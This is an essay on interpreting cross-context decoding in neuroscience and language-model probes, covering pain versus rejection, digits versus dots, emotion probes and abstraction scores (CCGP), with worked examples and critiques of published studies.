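The dispute began with findings that physical pain, others' pain and rejection activate the same brain regions. *The empathic brain and its dysfunction in psychiatric populations* describes a first fMRI study in which the anterior insula and anterior cingulate cortex were active both when people received a painful stimulus and when a signal indicated that someone else was receiving one. The insula is a fold of cortex deep in the side of the brain, and the cingulate runs along the inner surface of each hemisphere. Eisenberger and colleagues found that social exclusion activated much the same regions. According to *Pain Processing after Social Exclusion and Its Relation to Rejection Sensitivity*, a later meta-analysis confirmed this for the insula but not for the dorsal (upper) part of the cingulate. *Social rejection shares somatosensory representations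 with physical pain* (2011) found that even areas that support the sensory side of pain became active when people who had recently gone through an unwanted break-up looked at a photo of their ex-partner.

One problem with this evidence is that a region can contain separate, intermingled populations of neurons. Another is that these regions respond to many things besides pain. *Somatic and vicarious pain are represented by dissociable multivariate brain patterns* (Krishnan, Woo and colleagues, 2016) cites a meta-analysis of more than 3,500 imaging studies in which the anterior insula and dorsal cingulate were among the most frequently active regions across all kinds of tasks. *Nociceptive Local Field Potentials Recorded from the Human Insula* (Liberati, Klöcker and colleagues, 2016) reports electrode recordings from 47 sites in the insula, with responses to painful stimuli but also to vibrations,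 sounds and lights.

Decoders can help distinguish separate neural populations, which may produce different patterns across voxels, but they can't rule out a general response to anything arousing, because that could also produce a common pattern.

### Training a decoder against the rival condition

Woo, Koban and colleagues (2014), in *Separate neural representations for physical pain and social rejection*, scanned 60 people who had recently been through an unwanted break-up. On some trials participants saw a photo of their ex-partner or a friend, and on others they felt painful heat or warmth on the forearm. They rated the ex-partner and the painful heat about equally unpleasant. Forty of them had taken part in the 2011 study. Woo and colleagues, who included some of the researchers from that study, reversed its conclusion.

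A whole-brain decoder for pain distinguished heat from warmth in 92% of new participants, but distinguished photos of ex-partners from photos of friends in only 59%, which was not significantly better than chance. The decoder for rejection was 80% accurate on the photos and 59% accurate on heat versus warmth. The 95% interval for both 59% results is 47% to 72%, so the study can't rule out a fair amount of transfer.

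The decoders' training poses a bigger difficulty. Woo and colleagues trained the pain decoder to distinguish painful heat from all the other conditions, including the ex-partner photos, so that it would not learn something general, such as salience. This is a sensible way to build a specific marker of pain, but it also trains the decoder not to use whatever pain and rejection have in common.

Suppose activity varies along three directions: general aversiveness, something specific to heat pain, and something specific to rejection. Painful heat produces (1, 1, 0), the ex-partner produces (1, 0, 1), and the two controls, warmth and the friend, produce (0, 0, 0). A support vector machine, the type of classifier used in the study, finds the weights that leave the widest gap between the classes. If it is trained to separate heat from warmth, its weights are proportional to (1, 1, 0). It gives the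 ex-partner a score of 1 and the friend 0, so it transfers. If it is trained to separate heat from all three other conditions, its weights are proportional to (1, 2, −1), and both the ex-partner and the friend score 0. Transfer is at chance, although half of the squared distance between each aversive state and its control lies along the shared direction.

Training a decoder against the rival condition doesn't always remove transfer to it. Zhang, Qing and colleagues (2025), in *Neural Patterns of Social Pain in the Brain‐Wide Representations Across Social Contexts*, showed 65 people video clips of others being excluded from a group or separated from someone. A decoder trained to tell exclusion from all the other conditions, including separation, still told separation from company 71% of the time. The reverse test gave 73%, and a replication with 35 people gave 59% and 69%. Another decoder,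 trained to tell exclusion from separation directly, was right 100% of the time in the first group and 97% in the second. Two contexts can evidently be similar enough for transfer and still be easy to tell apart, though this last decoder may have relied partly on what the clips looked like.

Woo and colleagues argue that their result excludes a single factor such as salience. If both their patterns measured salience, the pain pattern would imply that heat was more salient than the ex-partner, and the rejection pattern would imply the opposite. They call this criterion separate modifiability. The argument is valid but applies only to those two patterns. The decoders in the three-direction example would pass the same test, even though much of the activity is shared.

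Woo and colleagues' local decoders are better evidence. They trained each one on a small sphere of voxels, comparing one aversive condition with only its own control, so the decoder could use any signal the conditions share. In the dorsal cingulate, the anterior insula and other regions that process pain, the decoders worked within each condition but didn't transfer significantly between conditions. They did transfer in several other regions, including the striatum and parts of the temporal lobe, which Woo and colleagues associate with memory, motivation and social inference. For the dorsal cingulate, Woo and colleagues also report accuracies of 85% and 71% within conditions and about 50% across them. But they chose that part of the cingulate because decoders had failed to transfer there in the same data, so the 50% adds little evidence.

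### Transfer from pain to disgust and unfairness

In *Felt and Seen Pain Evoke the Same Local Patterns of Cortical Activity* (2011), a different group, Corradi Dell'Acqua, Hofstetter and Vuilleumier, had found that felt and seen pain do share local patterns. They studied 28 women and found the overlap most clearly in the anterior insula. But the anterior insula's pattern for felt pain also resembled its pattern for unpleasant stimuli that involved no pain. According to a commentary, *Fine-grained analysis of shared neural circuits between perceived and observed pain* (2012), only the middle insula and middle cingulate shared information specific to pain.

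Corradi-Dell'Acqua, Tusche and colleagues (2016) tested this directly in the follow-up, *Cross-modal representations of first-hand and vicarious pain, disgust and fairness*. They gave 19 women painful electric shocks and disgusting liquids, along with mild versions of each. On other trials, a friend next to the scanner received them instead. The participants also considered offers from strangers on how to split ten euros, some of them very unfair. The researchers matched the shocks to the liquids in unpleasantness for each person. A decoder could still use unpleasantness to tell a painful shock from a mild one, which was intended, because the researchers wanted to test whether the brain codes unpleasantness in general.

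The left anterior insula and the cingulate apparently represent something that pain shares with other unpleasant events. In both regions, decoders transferred between pain and disgust with a d′ of at least 0.30 (d′ measures discrimination and is zero at chance; 0.30 corresponds to about 56% correct for an unbiased classifier). They also transferred between a participant's own pain and her friend's disgust, and between pain and unfair offers. The cingulate had looked specific to pain in 2011, but no longer did once the researchers tested more kinds of unpleasant event. In the right anterior insula, decoders worked within each condition about as well as on the left, but d′ between pain and disgust was only 0.02.

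In the pain and disgust tasks, a colored arrow showed participants beforehand whether the stimulus would be unpleasant, so a decoder could have transferred by detecting anticipation. The arrows before the money offers gave no such information, and transfer to unfairness still succeeded, which helps to exclude that explanation. The study didn't separate unpleasantness from arousal or salience. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues suggest separating them with exciting but pleasant stimuli. They accept that rejection might reuse a signal involved in physical pain, but only if that signal is a general code for unpleasantness.

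### Why local and whole-brain decoders disagree

Krishnan and colleagues concluded that felt and seen pain have separate representations. Their 28 participants received three levels of painful heat and, in another session, looked at photos of injured hands and feet while imagining that the injuries were their own. For felt pain, the researchers used the Neurologic Pain Signature, a set of voxel weights that earlier work had trained on heat. For seen pain, they trained a new set, the Vicarious Pain Signature, on participants' ratings of the photos. Each signature ranked high intensity above low in all 28 people when applied to its own kind of pain. When applied to the other kind, the Neurologic Pain Signature ranked them correctly in 32% of people and the Vicarious Pain Signature in 64%, neither significantly different from chance.

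Unlike the whole-brain decoders for pain and rejection, these two were not trained against each other, so their failure to transfer is more informative. But the sample is small, and a score of 64% in 28 people is compatible with a true rate from about 46% to 79%.

A whole-brain decoder can miss a code that is shared in only one region, because it adds up evidence from the whole brain. For example, the signature for felt pain has negative weights in some visual areas. Photos activate those areas strongly, which pushed the signature's response to every level of seen pain below zero. Any shared signal from the insula would have to be detectable despite this effect.

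Local decoders avoid that problem but may have too little signal. Krishnan and colleagues tried 181,129 small spheres of voxels, and the best one for seen pain explained only 1.8% of the variation in ratings, even within the photo session. In the dorsal cingulate, a decoder trained on photos scored 57% on other photos, not significantly above chance, so its failure on heat is not evidence of a separate code. The anterior insula result is more informative, because decoders there scored 89% within heat and 71% within photos, but below 54% across the two.

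Krishnan and colleagues argue that the earlier local patterns were too weak and too general to represent pain. They say such a pattern must track how much pain a person experiences, not respond to painless events, and generalize across types of pain. They also admit that their own method may not be as sensitive as possible to shared codes. Corradi-Dell'Acqua and colleagues agree that what their decoders shared was not specific to pain, so the two groups disagree less than their titles suggest. The transfer supports alignment for unpleasantness, at least in the left insula and the cingulate, but unpleasantness is a confound when the target is pain.

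### An unpleasant control without pain

In *Empathic pain evoked by sensory and emotional-communicative cues*, Zhou, Li and colleagues (2020) showed 238 people photos of limbs being injured and of faces in pain, each with harmless counterparts. The same people also saw unpleasant photos that involved no pain, along with neutral ones. The researchers mostly tested their decoders by forced choice, which meant identifying which of two recordings from one person was the unpleasant one. As with AUROC, adding the same amount to every score doesn't change the result.

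| Decoder trained on | Injured limbs | Faces in pain | Unpleasant but painless |
|---|---|---|---|
| Injured limbs | 96% | 69% | 58% |
| Faces in pain | 78% | 88% | 61% |
| Unpleasant but painless | 70% | 61% | 86% |

(The 86% appears to come from classifying recordings one at a time, which is harder.)

This control depends on how unpleasant and arousing the painless photos were. Separate groups of people rated the pictures on nine-point scales. Injured limbs and unpleasant painless photos were each 3.1 points more arousing than their harmless counterparts, and faces in pain were 1.7 points more arousing. The painless photos also had the largest difference in unpleasantness. If the decoder for limbs had relied only on arousal or unpleasantness, it should have done at least as well on the painless photos as on the faces. It scored 58% on the photos and 69% on the faces, so the control largely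 succeeded.

It didn't succeed completely, because 58% and 61% are both significantly above chance. The bottom row gives another estimate of the third factor's contribution. A decoder trained without any pictures of pain still reached 70% on limbs and 61% on faces. The decoders trained on the other kind of pain scored eight points higher on each. Most of their above-chance accuracy could therefore have come from general negative emotion.

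Zhou and colleagues emphasise the middle insula, where decoders transferred at 61% and 65% but scored a non-significant 56% on the painless photos. They take this as evidence of a code specific to pain. A decoder for negative emotion in the same region supports their reading, because it failed on both kinds of pain picture. But each accuracy figure has a standard error of about three points, so 56% is not reliably lower than 61%, and its difference from 65% is borderline. The whole-brain results are better evidence of specificity because the gaps between transfer and control scores are larger, even though the control scores were significant.

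The middle insula may also contain both kinds of code. *Intracranial human recordings reveal association between neural activity and perceived intensity* describes recordings from the insula of seven epilepsy patients who watched a woman in pain. Activity at some sites tracked her pain only when the patients saw her face, at others only when they saw someone hit her hand, and at others in both cases.

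Zhou and colleagues then trained a decoder on both kinds of picture together and tested it on 33 other people who had felt heat. It ranked high heat above low heat 94% of the time, whereas the Vicarious Pain Signature had failed to distinguish them. They suggest that the results differ because they had a larger sample and asked participants only to look at the pictures, while Krishnan and colleagues asked theirs to imagine and rate the pain.

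### The published signatures on new data

Li, Racey and colleagues (2024), in *Can the neural representation of physical pain predict empathy for pain*, tested all three signatures, without retraining, on datasets of 40, 71 and 64 people who had seen photos of hands and feet in painful and harmless situations. The Vicarious Pain Signature succeeded only when participants imagined themselves in the picture, as in its training, and then with only 61% accuracy. The matching instructions may explain that result, but they don't explain the results for the decoder from Zhou and colleagues. It was trained on people who simply watched, yet it failed in the dataset where participants simply watched and worked in the two where they had a task.

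Perhaps a quarter of people say that they feel pain when they see someone else in pain, and Li, Racey and colleagues call them responders. The signature for felt pain picked out the painful photos in 79% of responders (45 of 57) and 58% of non-responders (25 of 43), a significant difference. Differences in the share of responders might explain why earlier studies disagreed. However, the two datasets behind this comparison included 61 responders, so four are missing from the count. If the signature had failed in all four, the difference would no longer be significant.

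None of the three datasets had an unpleasant but painless condition. Responders may find injuries more upsetting, and the signature might respond to that. Li, Racey and colleagues mention an earlier study in which the signature distinguished levels of emotional intensity in ordinary unpleasant pictures better than chance, although its response didn't rise steadily with intensity. When they split the signature into 15 regions, the largest responses to painful photos came from the right anterior insula and the cingulate, both of which respond to many things besides pain.

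### Testing where the target is absent

The remedy is to test the decoder both on the contexts where it should work and on control conditions that share the suspected third factor but lack the target. The factor should differ between the classes at least as much in the control as in the transfer test, or a low control score means little. Researchers should also compare the two scores directly, because finding that one is significant and the other is not doesn't show that they differ. Training a decoder on the third factor and testing it on the target, as in the bottom row of the table, gives a floor for how much transfer the factor alone can produce.

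Such a control tests only the factors it includes, and specificity is usually a matter of degree. *Common and distinct neural representations of aversive somatic and visceral stimulation* compared several published signatures with the brain activity of 165 people during physical pain. The activity matched the pain signature best. It also matched the signatures for rejection and negative emotion, about 4 and 12 times more weakly, respectively, and both of these matches were statistically significant.

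Interventions need the same control. *Hypnotic analgesia reduces brain responses to pain seen in others* (Braboszcz, Brandao-Farinelli and Vuilleumier, 2017) found that when hypnosis dulled people's own pain, their brains also responded less to the pain of others. Both responses may depend on a common pain process, but hypnosis might instead reduce emotional responses in general. Measuring the response to unpleasant but painless pictures under hypnosis would help to distinguish these explanations. Woo and colleagues similarly suggest that when painkillers ease the distress of rejection, they could be acting through general pathways for unpleasant states.

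For language models, the third factor is often wording, and the equivalent control uses prompts or sentences that keep the wording but lack the target. For example, researchers could test the evaluation-awareness probe on questions about how judges score a gymnastics final, paired with similar questions that don't mention scoring. If the probe separated these as well as the original prompts, it would probably be detecting the wording.

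## Digits, dots and emotional text: transfer that works better in one direction

A transfer test can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. In 2009, Evelyn Eger and colleagues scanned people who saw a number from 2 to 8, as a digit or a set of dots, and held it in mind. *Neuronal foundations of human numerical representations* (Eger, 2016) reviews their results from the intraparietal sulcus, a groove in parietal cortex that is active in many number tasks. A decoder trained on dots was highly accurate on dots but at chance on digits. A decoder trained on digits was much less accurate on digits, but it lost no accuracy when tested on dots.

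The researchers took this as support for a model of how people learn number symbols, in which many neurons respond to quantities of objects and only some of them come to respond to the matching digits as well. A decoder trained on digits has to rely on voxels containing these shared neurons, which also respond to dots, but a decoder trained on dots can use every neuron that responds to dots, most of which carry no information about digits.

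A simpler possible explanation for the asymmetry is that the dots were much easier to decode than the digits. When one context is easier to decode than the other, transfer can be asymmetric even if the two codes are identical. Eger noted the difference in Live Science's *Scientists See Numbers Inside People's Heads*, and suggested that more neurons might encode numbers of objects than abstract symbols.

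### Why the easier test set wins

In the basic formula, transfer accuracy is Φ(cos t / s), where s is the noise in the context used for testing. Suppose the codes in contexts A and B overlap with cos t = 0.8, and the noise is 1.0 in A and 0.4 in B:

| Trained on | Tested on | Calculation | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | Φ(1 / 1.0) | 84% |
| B | B | Φ(1 / 0.4) | 99% |
| A | B | Φ(0.8 / 0.4) | 98% |
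| B | A | Φ(0.8 / 1.0) | 79% |

Transfer is 19 points better from A to B than from B to A. The overlap between the two directions can't explain this difference, because the angle between them is the same in both cases. In standard deviations, the transfer score is 2 against a ceiling of 2.5 when tested in B, and 0.8 against a ceiling of 1 when tested in A, so both scores are 0.8 of the ceiling.

The formula assumes that the decoder has found the best direction, which takes a lot of training data. *Generalization asymmetry in multivariate cross-classification* (van den Hurk and Op de Beeck, 2019) simulated what happens with realistic amounts, using a brain region modeled as a 30 by 30 grid of voxels, 392 of them informative. Half of the informative voxels responded twice as strongly to one condition as to the other, and the rest did the opposite. The two datasets each had 16 trials per condition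 and the same true patterns, and differed only in their noise.

When the two datasets were equally noisy, transfer worked equally well in both directions. When the signal-to-noise ratio was about 0.05 in one dataset and above 0.4 in the other, transfer from the noisier dataset to the cleaner one was more than ten points better than the reverse.

Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck explain this by the boundary that the classifier draws. Many boundaries separate clean data well, so the one it picks depends on a few examples and may work badly on noisier data. A more basic reason, suggested by the formula, is that noisy data are harder for any decoder to classify. In a rough calculation with their settings, a simple decoder based on the difference between the class averages scores about 80% when trained on noisy data and tested on clean data, and 72% in the other direction. A decoder trained on the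 noisy data would score only about 54% on new trials from the same dataset, so clean data produce the better decoder even for the noisy dataset.

Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck also varied how many informative voxels the two datasets shared. When the overlap was only partial, the asymmetry was smaller but appeared at smaller differences in noise. In another set of simulations, one dataset's informative voxels were a true subset of the other's. Decoders transferred better from the subset to the full set than in the other direction, and when the subset was a fifth of the full set, this happened even with equal noise. Either a subset or unequal noise can therefore produce the asymmetry that Eger and colleagues found. Van den Hurk and Op de Beeck conclude that researchers should infer a subset only if they can show that the noise levels are about the same.

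### A subset or a weaker signal

Equal noise isn't quite enough, because digits might activate the same voxels as dots but more weakly, which would also make them harder to decode. The within-context scores help distinguish these explanations. The table applies the formula to two cases with equal noise and the same ceilings. In one, digits use the same code as dots at half the strength. In the other, they activate only a quarter of the informative voxels, but at full strength.

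| | Digits to digits | Dots to dots | Digits to dots | Dots to digits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same code, half as strong | 84% | 98% | 98% | 84% |
| A quarter of the voxels | 84% | 98% | 84% | 69% |

If digits and dots shared the same code, a decoder trained on digits should do better on dots than on digits, and a decoder trained on dots should do at least as well on digits as one trained on digits. Eger and colleagues found neither. Their results look more like the bottom row, so unequal noise or signal strength alone probably doesn't explain them. However, two codes that overlap only partly, with neither contained in the other, can produce the same four scores with the right signal strengths.

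Chance performance on digits could have other causes. Eger reports that decoders could easily tell digits from dots of the same number, so the two formats produce different patterns overall. If that difference put all the digits on one side of the decoder's boundary, accuracy would fall to chance even if both formats shared a code for number. The same would happen if the decoder had learned to track the number of objects, since every digit is a single object.

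In two later studies, Bulthé and colleagues failed to find transfer even from digits to dots, and concluded that parietal cortex represents the number of objects rather than abstract quantity. Their participants compared each number with a standard as soon as it appeared, whereas those in the 2009 study first held it in mind. Eger suggests this difference in task could have hidden a shared component. *Shared Numerosity Representations Across Formats and Tasks Revealed with 7 Tesla fMRI* found transfer between the formats in parietal cortex in 39 people. But it averaged the two directions, so it doesn't show whether the original asymmetry is real.

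The same pattern of scores appears in research on consciousness. In *Distinct cortical codes and temporal dynamics for conscious and unconscious percepts*, Salti, Monto and colleagues (2015) briefly showed 12 people a line and then masked it, so that they noticed it on only some trials. The researchers kept the trials on which people located the line correctly, whether or not they had seen it. They then trained decoders on magnetic and electrical brain recordings to tell left from right. Decoders trained on unseen lines did equally well on seen ones. Late in the trial, decoders trained on seen lines gave the correct side an average probability of 57.5% for seen lines and 54.7% for unseen ones. Salti and colleagues concluded that seeing the line adds further codes for its location.

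They acknowledge that they can't rule out the same codes being more strongly active. If that were the only difference, decoders trained on unseen lines should have done better on seen ones, as in the top row of the table. The equal scores are only weak evidence for additional codes, because decoding was so close to chance that the study could easily have missed a small difference.

### Emotion with and without emotional words

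In *Whether, Not Which*, Keeman (2026) asked whether language models represent emotions or only recognise emotional words. He trained probes to sort texts into eight emotions, such as grief, rage and ecstasy. One set of texts had 80 crowdsourced examples with explicit emotional vocabulary. The other had 96 vignettes that Keeman, a clinical psychologist, wrote without such vocabulary. One grief vignette describes a table set for two, with one plate untouched and an urn at the other place.

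In all six models, probes transferred better from vignettes to keyword texts than in the other direction. The first four columns of numbers are Keeman's AUROCs, and the last is a prediction explained below.

| Model | Keyword ceiling | Vignette ceiling | Keywords to vignettes | Vignettes to keywords | Predicted vignettes to keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1B instruct | 0.999 | 0.933 | 0.809 | 0.924 | 0.96 |
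| Llama 1B base | 1.000 | 0.954 | 0.852 | 0.961 | 0.98 |
| Llama 8B instruct | 1.000 | 0.981 | 0.925 | 0.950 | 0.99 |
| Llama 8B base | 1.000 | 0.988 | 0.927 | 0.947 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 9B instruct | 1.000 | 0.987 | 0.921 | 0.956 | 0.98 |
| Gemma 9B base | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.943 | 0.958 | 0.99 |

Keeman suggests that vignettes give the probe a "purer, more generalizable emotion signal", whereas a probe trained on keyword texts learns to rely partly on words that the vignettes lack. But the keyword texts are also easier to classify in every model, which would favour transfer to them even if this interpretation were wrong.

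The last column estimates the AUROC a vignette-trained probe would reach on keyword text if the overlap were the same in both directions. In the smallest instruct model, the keyword-trained probe's AUROC of 0.809 on vignettes corresponds to 0.87 standard deviations, and the vignette ceiling of 0.933 corresponds to 1.50. Dividing the first by the second gives an overlap of 0.58. The keyword ceiling corresponds to 3.09, and multiplying that by 0.58 gives 1.80, or an AUROC of 0.96. For ceilings listed as 1.000, the column uses 0.9995, the lowest value that rounds to it. By this estimate, unequal separability alone would produce a larger asymmetry than Keeman found.

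The estimate is rough, because the formula is for two classes and 80 texts are too few to measure a ceiling so close to 1 precisely. If the true keyword ceiling were 0.99, the predictions would fall to between 0.91 and 0.95, up to four points below the observed scores. Unequal separability could explain most or all of the asymmetry, so the asymmetry isn't good evidence of a purer signal. Keeman also reports that the asymmetry shrinks from about 11 points in the 1B models to between 1.5 and 3.5 in the larger ones. Keeman takes this as a sign that the larger models' representations depend less on the type of text, but the gap between the two ceilings shrinks as well.

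Keeman's interpretation, which resembles the one for digits and dots, is that keyword texts contain everything in the vignettes plus a signal from the words. If so, and if the noise were equal, a probe trained on vignettes should do equally well on both sets. This is roughly true in the two 1B models. In the other four, the probe scores three to four points lower on keyword texts, so the vignettes probably contain something useful that the keyword texts lack, which might be topic. There were four vignettes for each combination of emotion and topic, so unless Keeman kept topics apart in cross-validation, most test vignettes would have had others on the same topic in the training set.

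He also copied activations from keyword texts into the model's processing of vignettes, and defined success as a shift toward the emotion of the source text. All 17 pairs with different emotions met this definition. He concludes that the copying transferred a general signal of emotional significance, not a specific emotion, but his definition of success would suggest that the specific emotion did transfer. This conflict makes it hard to draw a conclusion about shared use.

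### When the training data matter

Some asymmetries do come from the training data. Comparing two training sets on the same test set can reveal this, because the difficulty of the test stays constant. *How Much is Left?* (2026) describes probes that predict how many more tokens a model will write, and compares their error with a baseline that always guesses the test set's median. Across three models, probes trained on natural-language datasets beat this baseline in 29 of 44 transfers, but those trained on synthetic tasks beat it in only 2 of 28.

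On the benchmark MMLU-Pro, for example, a Llama probe trained on a synthetic task called Count was off by 229 tokens on average, worse than the floor of 172. A probe trained on the OpenThoughts dataset did better than the floor on the same test. The most likely reason is that the synthetic tasks were too narrow for a probe to learn anything general about length.

Variety in the training data also helped the preference probes that Gilg and colleagues trained under different personas. With the same number of tasks, training on four personas instead of one raised the average correlation on other personas from 0.49 to 0.71. Their probes were also asymmetric, with a median gap of 0.19 between the two directions. The probe for a contrarian persona predicted its own persona's preferences worst but transferred best, while the probe for the slacker did the reverse. (Researchers have found similar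 differences between grammatical constructions, some of which act mainly as sources of transfer and others as sinks.)

Some personas are harder to predict than others, which probably explains part of this asymmetry. The contrarian's own probe was the least accurate, so testing it on other personas always means testing it on easier ones. But probes trained on other personas did worst on the sadist, not the contrarian, so something else must also differ between the personas.

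### Reporting all four scores

Researchers often leave out the numbers needed to interpret an asymmetry, either by reporting only one direction of transfer or by averaging the two. *Role of the left intraparietal sulcus in the comprehension of action intensity*, an fMRI study, uses the average as its main result but also analyses each direction separately, which is better than reporting the average alone.

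When the two directions differ, van den Hurk and Op de Beeck would base the conclusion on the better one, especially when researchers can predict which it will be. This is reasonable if the question is whether the codes overlap at all, since testing on the cleaner set is more sensitive. But choosing the direction after seeing the results allows two chances for a false positive. The prediction can also fail. *Multivariate cross-classification* describes a study of native Portuguese speakers in which decoders did slightly better from Portuguese to English than the reverse, and suggests that training on the stronger representation may help.

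It is safer to compare each transfer score with the ceiling of the context it was tested in, which requires reporting all four scores. Researchers can then add noise to the easier dataset until its ceiling matches the other's, or select examples that are equally hard to classify, and repeat the transfer test. If the asymmetry disappears, the difference in difficulty is enough to explain it. If it remains, the cause could be narrower training data, a shift in overall activity, or noise that varies along different directions in the two contexts.

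According to the formula, matching the ceilings removes the asymmetry even when one code is a subset of the other. In the example with a quarter of the voxels, both directions would then score 69%. Asymmetry is therefore not a good test for a subset. A more direct test would be to look for voxels that distinguish digits but not dots, because there would be none if the digit code were a subset of the dot code.

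## Hidden task rules in monkeys, people and language models: transfer to unseen combinations

Two contexts give only two transfer scores, one in each direction, and a quirk of those contexts can make either one high. An experiment that changes several variables allows many more tests. *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex* (Bernardi, Benna and colleagues, 2020) developed a procedure for such tests in monkeys, and other researchers have since applied it to people and language models performing much the same task.

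They taught two monkeys to look at one of four familiar images and then either release a button or keep holding it. For two of the images a correct response earned a drink, and for the other two it only avoided a time-out. After 50 to 70 trials, the correct action for every image reversed without warning. The monkeys got the first image after a switch wrong, as one would expect, but did better than chance on the others before seeing them under the new rule. They had apparently inferred that the rule had changed. (The paper calls the hidden rule the "context", but here it is the target of the decoding.)

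Three variables describe each trial: the rule, the value (drink or no drink) and the action. Together they make eight conditions. The average activity in each condition is a point in a space with one axis per neuron, and the procedure measures how these points are arranged.

### Two scores for an arrangement

Cross-condition generalization performance (CCGP) is a linear decoder's accuracy on combinations of variables left out of its training data, averaged over the possible choices of which combinations to leave out.

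The parallelism score uses no decoder. It is the average cosine between vectors that each connect a condition on one side of the target to a condition on the other. The choice of pairs is not always obvious, so Bernardi and colleagues try every one-to-one pairing and keep the highest score.

Four conditions are enough to show how both scores work. Suppose they have these positions:

| Condition | Square | Tetrahedron |
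|---|---|---|
| Rule 1, drink | (1, 1, 0) | (1, 1, 1) |
| Rule 1, no drink | (1, −1, 0) | (1, −1, −1) |
| Rule 2, drink | (−1, 1, 0) | (−1, 1, −1) |
| Rule 2, no drink | (−1, −1, 0) | (−1, −1, 1) |

In the square, a decoder trained on the two "drink" conditions uses only the first coordinate, so it also identifies the rule in the "no drink" conditions. The arrow from rule 2 to rule 1 is (2, 0, 0) for both "drink" and "no drink", so the parallelism score is 1.

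Raising two opposite corners of the square and lowering the other two produces the tetrahedron. A flat boundary can now separate any two conditions from the other two, and a decoder trained on all four identifies the rule as well as before. But a decoder trained on only the "drink" conditions gives equal weight to the first and third coordinates. The "no drink" conditions then score 1 − 1 = 0 and −1 + 1 = 0, which puts both exactly on the boundary, so transfer is at chance. The arrows, (2, 0, 2) and (2, 0, −2), are at right angles, so their cosine is 0. The other pairing gives the same cosine.

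With Gaussian scatter of 0.5 around each point, the results are:

| Arrangement | Decoder trained on all four | CCGP | Parallelism score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square | 98% | 98% | 1 |
| Corners moved half as far | 98% | 91% | 0.6 |
| Tetrahedron | 98% | 50% | 0 |
| Slanted square | 92% | 51% | 1 |

In the slanted square, the drink also shifts activity along the direction that codes the rule, so the first coordinates are 2 and 0 with a drink and 0 and −2 without. The arrows are still parallel, but a boundary at 1, halfway between the "drink" conditions, puts both "no drink" conditions on the same side. Bernardi and colleagues warn of such cases. AUROC for the "no drink" conditions would still be nearly 100%, because shifting both conditions equally doesn't change it.

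The second row shows that a high CCGP, like any high transfer score, doesn't imply invariance: the arrows there are 53 degrees apart.

### What eight conditions add

There are 35 ways to divide eight conditions into two groups of four. For each of these balanced groupings, Bernardi and colleagues trained decoders on three conditions from each side and tested them on the two left out. There are four choices on each side, so CCGP averages 16 splits, and one odd pair of conditions can't decide the result. (The splits share most of their training data, so they are far from 16 independent tests.)

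Three of the groupings correspond to the rule, the value and the action. Most of the others mean nothing in the task. If these arbitrary groupings transferred as well as the rule did, the rule's score would not show that the activity is organized around the rule.

To find out how high CCGP can get by chance, the researchers moved each condition's cloud of recordings to a random position, keeping the overall spread the same, and recalculated the score many times. This null model is better than shuffling the labels, which removes all the information about the conditions. Random positions usually leave every grouping decodable and remove only the consistent directions.

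They also checked the method on a small neural network trained to report whether a handwritten digit from 1 to 8 was odd or even and whether it was above 4. Decoders could read all 35 groupings from its last hidden layer almost perfectly, but only the two it was trained to report had a CCGP significantly above chance.

CCGP values from different papers are not always comparable because they can use different train-test splits. *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry* (Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi, 2024) trains the decoder with all the other variables fixed at one setting and tests it on every other setting. This is usually harder than training on three conditions from each side.

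### Which variables passed in monkeys

Bernardi and colleagues recorded 1,378 neurons in the hippocampus, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the anterior cingulate cortex. The table shows where CCGP was above chance. For the period before the image appeared, value and action are those of the previous trial.

| | Hippocampus | Prefrontal | Cingulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule, before image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
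| Value, before image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action, before image | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rule, after image | Yes | No | Barely |
| Value, after image | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Action, after image | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Ordinary decoding would not have revealed most of these differences. Decoders identified the rule with about 90% accuracy both in the cingulate before the image appeared and in the prefrontal cortex afterward. At those times, CCGP was about 80% in the cingulate but at chance in the prefrontal cortex, a contrast similar to that between the square and the tetrahedron.

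Even where variables passed the CCGP test, the code was not invariant. Decoding accuracy averaged over all 35 groupings of the eight conditions was between 70% and 75% before the image appeared. The researchers simulated data with the eight conditions at the corners of a box, adjusted to give the same CCGP as the real data. Average decoding accuracy was significantly lower in the simulations, so the real neurons must also have carried information about particular combinations of variables.

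The link to behavior is less secure, because the data don't show that CCGP for the rule fell more than ordinary decoding accuracy when the monkeys made a mistake. The drops were similar in the prefrontal cortex (6.9 points for CCGP and 6.3 for decoding) and in the cingulate (6.5 and 5.3). Only the CCGP drop was statistically significant, but this is weak evidence that the arrangement matters more than the information, because the prefrontal decoding estimate was three times as noisy.

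### The same task in people

In *Abstract representations emerge in human hippocampal neurons during inference*, Courellis, Minxha and colleagues (2024) gave a similar task to 17 epilepsy patients with electrodes in their brains. The patients learned whether to press left or right for each of four images, and the correct answers all reversed every 15 to 32 trials. The researchers analyzed 36 sessions and 2,694 neurons, 494 of them in the hippocampus. *A Study on the Content, Format, and Implementation of Neural Representations*, Courellis's doctoral thesis (2025), includes an earlier version of the paper with these details.

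A session counted as showing inference if the patient did better than chance on the first new image after the error that revealed a switch. In those sessions, the rule and the image pair both passed the cross-context generalization test in the hippocampus after the image appeared (the two images in a pair always had the same correct response as each other). Neither variable passed there in sessions without inference. In some other areas one variable passed, such as the response in the pre-supplementary motor area, but the rule and the image pair both passed only in the hippocampus.

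A further analysis tested whether a decoder trained to identify the rule from one image would transfer to another. In sessions without inference, the rule was often decodable for particular images, but CCGP between images was no better than chance. In sessions with inference, CCGP was significantly higher (p = 0.012), while ordinary decoding accuracy rose from 63% to 67% (p = 0.065). Courellis concludes that the format of the code changed. The results suggest this, but p = 0.065 is weak evidence that ordinary decoding accuracy stayed the same.

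Sessions with and without inference came partly from different people, who might differ in other ways, so it helps to compare sessions from the same patients. After the first session, the researchers explained the hidden rule to everyone. Five patients began to infer switches only then, and the rule became decodable in their hippocampal neurons, though its CCGP was barely significant (p = 0.047). Four other patients still didn't infer switches after the same explanation, and the rule never became decodable in their neurons. Both groups are small, and the first had only 75 to 93 hippocampal neurons per session, but practice and instructions alone can't explain the difference between them.

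### The same measures in language models

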